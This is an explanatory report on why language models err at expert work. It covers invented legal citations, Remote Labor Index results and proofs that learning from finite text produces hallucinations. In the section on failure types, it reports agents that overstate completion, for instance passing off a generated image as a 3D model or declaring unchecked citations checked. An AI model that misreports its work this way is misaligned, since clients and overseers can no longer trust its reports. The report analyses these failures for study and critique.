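# Why language models are unreliable at expert work: architecture, finite data or training incentives

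## What could be to blame: the design, the data or the reward?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these programs on very large collections of writing, then adapt them into assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these assistants for expert work, meaning the text, analysis, code or design that trained professionals normally produce. The assistants do much of this work well, but they also state falsehoods with confidence and sometimes present half-finished work as complete.

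Researchers disagree about why language models are unreliable at expert work. Some blame the architecture, the structure a model uses to compute an output from an input. Others blame the limited amount of text that any model can learn from. Still others blame incentives, arguing that training and testing reward answers that look right over admissions of uncertainty. Each explanation calls for a different fix, so misidentifying the cause could lead to an expensive fix that changes very little.

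Legal citations are a convenient way to compare the three explanations, because a cited case either exists or does not. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which the judge found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defense brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations.

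In a simpler, made-up example, a lawyer asks a model for a memo on whether a landlord must look for a new tenant when the old one leaves early. The memo explains the rule clearly and cites *Harrow v. Tilden Estates*, with a volume, page and year, but no court decided such a case. Where did the citation come from?

### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes what happens when a user types a question. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up an embedding, the list of numbers that initially represents the token, and adds information about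 the token's position.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks, often dozens of them. The main operation in each block is attention, which lets the representation of one token draw on the tokens before it. In the notation of the 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, by Jurafsky and Martin, the block computes a query vector *q* for the current token, and a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* for that token and every earlier one. The score *q·k*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each query or key vector, measures how relevant each token is to the current one. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Through attention, the word "landlord" on page one can affect what the model writes on page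 three. A small feedforward network then transforms each position separately, and the next block repeats both steps.

After the last block, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by probability, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special end token.

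The format of a legal citation is easy to predict even when the facts are not. In the landlord memo, thousands of surnames could follow "See", but once a surname is in place, "v." is almost certain to come next, followed by a second party, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page and a year. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who had collected 1,600 court documents with AI errors from 35 countries, says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that citations always look alike, so a model can easily fill in the template.

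This loop doesn't include a search of a law library unless someone connects one. But "I found no case on this point" is also a string of tokens, so the loop can produce it just as well as it can produce *Harrow*. Which one it produces depends on probabilities learned in training.

### What training optimizes

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each next token in its training text, and the training program computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a base model, which approximates the distribution of its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points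 out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

A base model makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early system that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Further training, called post-training, turns a base model into something people can use. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict the responses in a large set of worked examples. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The last stage uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer.

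Preference rewards usually come from a second model, which learns from human comparisons to score new answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle tastes that are hard to quantify. The preferred answer can also be false, as in one of the pairs Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, which asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. Another pair asks what malaria is, and the rejected answer is "I don't know what malaria is." Rejecting that answer is sensible, since malaria is easy to explain, but thousands of such pairs might unintentionally teach a model to avoid admitting ignorance even when it doesn't know the answer.

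Verifiable rewards avoid some of this. A program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the score is the same every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is harder to exploit than a learned approximation of human taste. But this only works for tasks a program can check. For the landlord memo, a program could look up whether each cited case exists, but it could not so easily score the quality of the argument.

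### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination, such as *Harrow*, is a plausible but false statement that a model gives as fact. Courts sometimes need a narrower definition, like the one in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). The judge counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if it was not at the location the lawyer cited and had nothing to do with the point at issue. The judge did not count typing errors or real cases whose holdings the brief had completely misdescribed, but did call the misdescribed cases grossly misleading. A misdescribed holding is still a hallucination in the wider sense, and arguably a worse one for the lawyer, because the case turns up in a search.

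An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or, in the memo, "I found no case directly on point."

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain.

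A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that always answers wrongly and assigns zero confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but hallucinates every time. The lawyer's problem is of this kind if the model gave *Harrow* a low probability and the memo included it without expressing any doubt.

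### "Inherent" and "incentive"

People often call hallucination inherent to language models, and they can mean at least three things by it.

Some blame the transformer design. *Incentives or Ontology* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), a rebuttal of OpenAI's position, calls the unreliability an "architectural inevitability" of transformers. If that is right, a different design might avoid the problem.

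Others mean that unreliability is inherent to anything that learns from finite text. Kalai and colleagues make this kind of argument in their 2025 paper. Their analysis assumes only that a model is fitted to the distribution of language, so it applies to models that aren't transformers and even to those that don't predict the next word. On this view, replacing the transformer would not solve the problem.

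The broadest meaning is that error is inherent to any computing system. Some questions can't be answered because information is missing or the question is ambiguous, and no single program can solve certain problems in every case, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. OpenAI accepts the narrower claim that accuracy will never reach 100% on real-world questions, but it denies that this makes hallucination inevitable, because a model can abstain. The broad claim also does little to explain the landlord memo, because an ordinary legal database can show in seconds whether *Harrow* exists.

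"Incentive" is ambiguous too. It can mean the reward in post-training, which changes the weights directly. If the people who compare memos prefer those with confident citations, training makes confident citations more likely.

The reward can also mean the benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that such scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. So a benchmark can favor guessing even if none of its questions are used in training. For example, a developer might test one version of a model that always names a case and another that sometimes leaves a gap, then release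 the version with the higher score. A company can change its own training reward, but changing the benchmarks takes agreement across the field.

### Three accounts of the same citation

According to the architecture explanation, the transformer was working as designed when it produced *Harrow*. The model stores statistical associations among tokens, but no component detects whether a string of tokens refers to anything. The associations usually match the facts on subjects that its training text covered densely. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that where the text was thin, the model fills the gap with something coherent. They accept that rewards can make guesses rarer and that a model can learn to output "I don't know," but they deny that it can tell when those words are appropriate. They propose an outside check that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain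 when the claim fails. Asking a chatbot to review its own brief, as the trademark lawyer apparently did, would not provide such a check.

The finite-data explanation starts from the difference between patterns and arbitrary facts. Spelling follows rules, so a model makes fewer errors as its training text grows, but it cannot work out a birthday that does not appear in the text. Case names are more like birthdays. A real case that the text never mentions can be indistinguishable from one that nobody ever decided, so a model that has learned the general form of citations will give some probability to both. Any other learner with the same text would have the same problem. The remedy is to supply the missing facts, through more training text or by looking them up at the time of writing, or to have the model abstain.

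Proponents of the theory about rare facts point out that it would predict few invented references, since publications tend to be mentioned in many places, yet invented references are a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be responsible, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. To the extent that it is, some of the blame shifts back to the model. Court decisions are probably a mixed case, since famous ones appear in many places while a minor trial ruling may hardly appear at all.

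On the incentive explanation, where *Harrow* came from matters less than why it survived post-training. Base models make such errors, and post-training could have replaced them with "I found no case," but the people and tests that judged the model's answers gave more credit to a memo that looked complete. The same pressure would explain why a model ends a memo by assuring the lawyer that every citation has been checked when none has. The fix would be to penalize confident errors more heavily than abstentions, both in training and in the main benchmarks. This assumes that something inside the model separates shaky citations from solid ones, which a new reward could build on. Ackermann and Emanuilov reject that assumption, and this is probably the deepest disagreement between the two camps.

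### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, and their supporters sometimes acknowledge this. Kalai and colleagues combine two of them, arguing that limited text causes errors and grading makes them persist. They also accept that an architecture can add errors of its own. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues for the architecture explanation but accepts that reinforcement learning further rewards polished, complete answers. In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort causes into data, training and inference, but let the categories overlap because one fault can contribute to another.

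The remaining question is how much the design, the data and the reward each contribute, which can be tested by changing one and holding the others fixed. An outside check should help under all three explanations, so its success is weak evidence for any of them. Changing only the reward is a much more informative test, provided researchers look at which questions the model newly declines to answer as well as how many.

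| Change | Architecture explanation | Finite-data explanation | Incentive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward, same architecture | More abstentions, but they fall on real and invented cases alike | Abstentions can replace false citations; the model names no more real cases than before | False citations drop sharply, and abstentions fall mostly where the model would have been wrong |
| New architecture, same reward | False citations drop if the new design ties claims to facts | Little change if the training text is the same | Little change; the new design also learns to guess |
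| Outside check added | False citations stop wherever the check reaches; nothing else achieves this | False citations drop, because the check supplies missing facts | Caught errors drop; guessing continues where the check cannot reach, as with misdescribed holdings |
| Task becomes easy to verify, so that a program can score it in training | Little lasting change unless the check stays attached during use | Gains where there is a rule to learn, few for one-off facts | Large gains, because the reward now follows correctness instead of appearance |

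## How do current systems fail at expert work, and are they failing less?

Failures in expert work are rarely as clear-cut as an invented case. A floor plan may have a door in the wrong wall, or a video may stop halfway through the script. One of the broadest measures of such failures is the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, introduced it in October 2025.

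### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers, mostly bought work they had already done, and kept 240 projects after review. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large jobs raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

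An AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. So the evaluators judge overall whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. They agreed in 94.4% of cases, but agreement was easy when nearly every submission failed, and the researchers expect it to drop as the work improves.

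The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. A human wouldn't necessarily score 100%, since a second competent freelancer would probably do worse than the first on some projects.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which would have earned it $1,720 of a possible $143,991. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

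Some reports from that summer give Fable 5 a score of 16.1% instead. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 passes. The revised figure of 15.8%, which the center repeated on July 29 in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), is 38 passes out of 240, so presumably three of the remaining 22 projects passed.

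Both figures are now out of date. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), from a Dutch news site, reproduces the leaderboard of November 10, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 at 17.1%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the same top three scores, taken from Anthropic's published comparisons. The best agent still fails on almost six projects in ten, and the next best on nearly eight.

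### What was wrong with the failed work

Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the evaluators' written comments from roughly 400 evaluations in the first round of tests. The most common fault was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of the submissions. Another 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent from one file to the next. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one submission could have several faults.

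Some of the failures were obvious. Agents submitted child-like drawings made of basic shapes, an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and images of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Scale AI describes a jewelry project in which the agent was supposed to change the diamond cut in an existing picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two new images of rings that didn't match each other.

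Those percentages describe the agents of October 2025, and by July 2026 some failures had become harder to spot. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that supposedly showed its 3D model of the finished room. The Center for AI Safety found that the picture came from an image generator and that the 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D file. The center also tried using an AI agent as a judge. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%.

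### Why other tests give much higher scores

In early 2026, models that failed almost every project on the Remote Labor Index were beating professionals on another test. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organization Epoch AI, compares the index with OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
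|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 1,320 expert-written tasks from 44 occupations | 480 expert-written tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare with a professional's work | People compare with a professional's work | A language model applies a checklist |
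| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The GDPval figure is the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work (60%) or called it a tie (14%). Later results are harder to compare with human work. OpenAI has an internal successor, GDPval v2, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives only the new model's gain over its predecessor, 6.2 percentage points. Another version, GDPval-AA, ranks models against one another and includes no human work.

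The greater length of freelance projects does not seem to explain the gap. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, yet models scored far lower on it than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety also found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took humans longer. By contrast, the mostly software-based tests that the evaluator METR uses to estimate how long a task a model can handle show lower success on longer tasks.

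The type of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, which suit a language model, and the prompt and attached files contain nearly everything the model needs. Some tasks have also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham mention one that requires analyzing the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, though a model with web access can now look up what happened. In APEX-Agents, the model has to find the relevant documents among unrelated files, and the task writers revised their tasks to make them harder for models. The Remote Labor Index requires a finished product, often in a format that language models handle poorly.

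All three tests leave out much of what makes professional work difficult. The model receives one prompt and delivers one result, so it never has to find out what a vague client wants, respond to feedback, or know a company's policies and history with a customer. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a near-perfect score would not show that a model could replace professionals, only that they would spend more time delegating and checking. Many occupations are also barely tested. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 benchmarks and finds that only 208 of 923 US occupations have even one task with five or more test prompts.

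To get closer to real conditions, Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. Partial credit can be misleading, because a report that is two-thirds right still needs someone to find and fix the rest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

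Success rates also vary widely within one job. Agents used by OpenAI's research staff succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved complex code for running models, according to company figures described in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Invented citations outside the laboratory

Benchmarks measure performance on tests, but most failures in ordinary workplaces go unrecorded. Invented court citations are an exception because opposing lawyers and judges look them up.

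The size of Damien Charlotin's collection of such documents doesn't prove that models invent cases more often than they used to, because the total also rises when more lawyers use AI and when more judges check. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI, including those with no errors. The collection does show that the problem has survived years of publicity and sanctions.

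Developers now treat invented citations as a serious fault. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments, a single invented citation reduces a submission's score to zero on the main measure. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK. Some experienced users think such errors are no longer the main problem. Ethan Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, that the remaining gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, and that this makes them harder to describe.

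Less dramatic failures show up mainly in surveys. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. Forty percent said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the past month, which they or a colleague then had to redo. The survey is from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the newest models, and the workers decided for themselves what counted as low quality.

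### Missing knowledge, faulty reasoning, losing track and overstated completion

"Incomplete" and "inconsistent" describe the finished product rather than how the model came to produce it, so comparing the architecture, finite-data and incentive explanations requires a different way of sorting failures.

Some failures come from missing knowledge, where the model needs a fact that is not in the prompt or the files and that it did not reliably learn in training. *Harrow* is an example, and looking up the case would prevent the error. Others come from faulty reasoning, where the model has the information but draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a memo might misstate the holding of a real case even though its full text was in the prompt, so a legal database wouldn't help.

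A model can also lose track of an early instruction or decision, which then stops influencing later work. The house that changes from one view to the next is probably an example. A model can also overstate completion by presenting work as finished or checked when it is not. The bathroom picture is an example, and so is a file that won't open, if the agent had declared it ready for the client. The Center for AI Safety observes that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output.

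One faulty product can have several causes. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists Google's Veo 3, which makes clips of about eight seconds, among the tools that the agents could use. The agent that submitted the eight-second video may have generated one clip and lost track of the requested length, or it may have noted while working that the video was far too short and submitted it anyway. An evaluator who sees only the finished file can't tell which of these happened.

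Many failures in the biggest category, poor quality, don't fit any of these descriptions. A robotic voice-over may be due only to a weak speech generator, and Brand and Burnham note that an agent inherits the faults of the tools it calls. Such failures are weak evidence about whether the language model itself is unreliable.

### What the rising scores can show

The newer models are probably still transformers, since nearly all current language models are, though developers publish few details. If so, the rise to 41.3% did not come from a new architecture, and it refutes any claim made in October 2025 that a transformer could never complete more than a few percent of these projects.

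The same scores would fit a ceiling at 60% or 95%, or the narrower claim that models will always get some facts wrong, since a client may accept a project despite a small mistake. Pass-or-fail scores can also jump suddenly after modest gains on many near misses, because they don't rise until the work is good enough to accept. Mazeika and colleagues saw steady progress when evaluators compared agents with one another, even while every agent's pass rate was below 3%. The Center for AI Safety says that the top score has been doubling every three months, but that pace can't continue for long, because two more doublings from 41.3% would take it past 100%.

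The test conditions changed along with the models. At first, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5.

Better conditions can't explain the whole rise. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the earliest agents but scored only about 4%. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same time limit and kind of critic. Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but its tokens also cost more.

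So the models themselves improved, but the scores don't show why. A new model may be larger than the last one and also have different training data and rewards. Fable 5.2's jump would support the incentive explanation if Anthropic rewarded the model for design work that experts had approved, or the finite-data explanation if the model simply trained on many more technical drawings. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which raises scores more than usefulness.

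The gains were also uneven. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, compares Fable 5.2 with the best earlier Claude models. The score without tools rose from 49 to 75 on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. The score on the Legal Agent Benchmark rose from 6.4% to 7.2%, and the score on PhysicianBench fell from 68% to 64%, which Anthropic attributed to noise. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of visual work, so the sharp rise in scores there may reflect progress in design more than in law or medicine.

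A model can improve at professional tasks while hallucinating more. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 led two tests of knowledge work, but that its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, was 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor's. This means that when Opus 5 failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer half the time instead of abstaining. The rate is not the share of all its answers that were false.

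## Does learning from text make some errors unavoidable?

A mathematical proof can show whether some errors will always remain, which rising benchmark scores cannot, but it applies only to models and errors as it defines them. The proof most relevant to practice is by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, who released a preprint in September 2025 and published the final version in *Nature* in April 2026. They prove that a model trained to imitate a finite amount of text will produce certain kinds of falsehood, even if the text contains none.

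Some programs make no errors. OpenAI's preprint mentions one that always replies "I don't know" and another that only repeats passages from an error-free training text. But pretraining rewards giving realistic probabilities to unseen text, and both programs do this badly. The proof therefore has to connect errors to that goal.

### Producing an answer and judging one

The proof compares producing a valid response with judging whether a given response is valid. For a question about someone's birthday, the plausible responses divide into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. If dates must follow a fixed format and we ignore leap years, V contains the right date and "I don't know", and E contains the 364 wrong dates.

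Let *p* be the distribution that the training text comes from, which gives errors zero probability, and let *p̂* be the model's distribution. The error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to responses in E.

The judging task is called "Is it valid?" Half of its test items come from *p* and are therefore valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can do this task without extra training, by accepting a response if *p̂* gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of items that this rule gets wrong. The theorem is then:

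err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces the responses the rule accepts and how often those responses occur in *p*. When there are many questions, |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any one question, and |E| is the smallest number of errors for any one question.

Suppose a model misjudges 10% of the test items about birthdays and has a δ of 0.01. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 0.18, so at least 18% of the model's responses about birthdays are false.

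The proof treats the two ways of misjudging a response separately:

1. The rule may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test items, but the rule accepted it because the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. So every accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as it does to err_iiv.
2. The rule may reject a valid response. Since *p* contains only valid responses, these mistakes add half of *p*'s total probability for rejected responses to err_iiv.
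3. The model gives the rejected responses nearly the same total probability as *p* does, to within δ. Very little of it can go to valid responses, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors.
4. Adding the two parts together gives the bound.

None of these steps depends on a transformer, a neural network or next-word prediction, so the theorem applies to any system that assigns a probability to each response.

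### How a model escapes the bound

Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. Suppose we multiply the probability of every accepted response by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to *s* has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in *s* would lower the loss.

A low δ doesn't require any knowledge, because a model that gives every possible response the same probability has a δ of zero. But a low δ does rule out abstaining much more often than abstentions appear in the training text.

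Suppose that 90% of the answers to birthday questions in the training text are dates and the other 10% are "I don't know". Two models are asked about people whose birthdays never appeared in that text. One gives dates and "I don't know" in the same proportions as the text, spreading its guesses evenly over all 365 dates. The other always says "I don't know".

| | Copies the text | Always abstains |
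|---|---|---|
| Responses that give a date | 90% | 0% |
| Misclassification rate (err_iiv) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Miscalibration (δ) | 0 | 0.90 |
| Lower bound on errors | 0.89 | None |
| Actual error rate | 0.90 | 0 |

Neither model has learned any of the birthdays, so they are equally bad at judging whether a date is correct. The second avoids errors only because its δ is so large that the bound no longer constrains it. Pretraining would never produce this model, since assigning zero probability to dates gives an infinite loss whenever a date comes next. Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't prevent errors either, because the first model learns to abstain as often as abstentions appear in the text and guesses the rest of the time.

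This is why OpenAI's preprint calls hallucinations inevitable only for base models. It describes a simple system that never hallucinates, which combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The *Nature* version adds that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in the sense of δ. Such a model can abstain far more often than its training text does, and its stated confidence can still match how often it is right.

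Post-training can therefore remove these errors in principle. Kalai and colleagues argue, separately from the theorem, that the errors persist because tests reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

To use the bound, one needs to know err_iiv. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the training text itself. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, so that knowing some answers is no help with the others. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

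err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a billion examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the error rate is at least 19%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.90, so the bound is nearly useless.

The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 12%. In the same way, a singleton rate of 20% suggests that about 20% of future questions with a definite answer will be ones the training text never answered.

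The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, then treats the answers the model never saw as if they were picked at random after training finished. This works because the model's output can't depend on those answers. On average, any rule for judging them is then no better than a coin toss, so err_iiv is about half of the missing share. The main theorem multiplies err_iiv by 2, which brings the figure back to the whole share.

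The theorem allows a model to get the singletons themselves right. The supplement describes such a model, a calibrated learner that memorizes every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the rest. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the lower bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result, which did not include questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is posts about what someone ate for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. The result assumes that false statements of this kind far outnumber true ones and that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala warned against treating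 it as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 movie records each. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the false share to be lower than the share of records that appeared once because miscalibration also rose. Four small transformers trained on made-up biographies also hallucinated more when more of the facts were rare. This is good evidence for the finite-data explanation, since bigram models and transformers have very little in common.

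Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. They repeated 5% of T5-Small's training examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. With two GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. So architecture affected which remedy worked. All four models in the study are tiny by current standards. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal.

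### The puzzle of invented references

The theory does not easily explain invented references, because most publications appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them, and suggest that a different architecture or learning algorithm might prevent it. They also recommend having the model look facts up in a database as it writes, even if the database contains only facts from the training text. If that worked, the problem would be how the model stores facts, since the database would add no new ones.

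The 2026 theorem allows for such faults. A model can have a high err_iiv because the facts are missing from its training text, or because no setting of its weights could represent them well. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second case with trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give both sentences the same continuations, and at least half of its answers are wrong. Training on more text wouldn't fix this, but using more of the preceding words to make each prediction would.

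In a more recent example, OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3. Models receive tokens such as "D/EEP/SEE/K" rather than single letters, which makes counting harder. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, counts letters reliably because it first spells out the word in a chain of thought, intermediate text that it can use as working memory.

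We therefore can't tell from the theorem alone whether data or architecture produced *Harrow*, the invented case in the landlord memo. If the relevant real cases hardly appear in the training text, missing data is a plausible cause. If they appear hundreds of times and the model still invents a case, it probably stores or retrieves the real ones badly.

### What the theorem implies for expert work

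Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training text. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and find that a model that produces new statements will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. To avoid hallucinating, the model has to stick to statements it has seen, which may include "I don't know."

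But experts produce true statements that nobody has written before, often by applying a known rule to new facts. A lawyer who knows the rule about finding a new tenant can apply it to a landlord whom no text has mentioned. Das and Srivastava's framework cannot represent such reasoning, because it treats every unseen statement as an equally good guess. Kalai and Vempala exclude facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic, and say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate them. Their bound therefore applies much better to the names, dates and citations in a memo than to the memo's argument.

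Human experts have the same problem with facts they never learned. A lawyer who had to state strangers' birthdays as often as birthdays appear in obituaries would get nearly all of them wrong. But lawyers don't have to match that frequency, and can look things up or admit that they don't know.

Unlike most impossibility results, the theorem gives an error rate, but only for a calibrated model answering questions that resemble its training examples. That rate can't be used to predict how often a finished assistant with access to a legal database will make errors. Even for a base model, calculating the rate would require knowing how many case citations appear only once in the training text.

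### Can any computer program avoid hallucination?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. They use diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

For any list of models that a program can generate, we can define the correct answers to a set of questions so that every model gets at least one wrong. The list can be infinite, so it can include every model that works within the time limits of current ones. We define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on for every model on the list.

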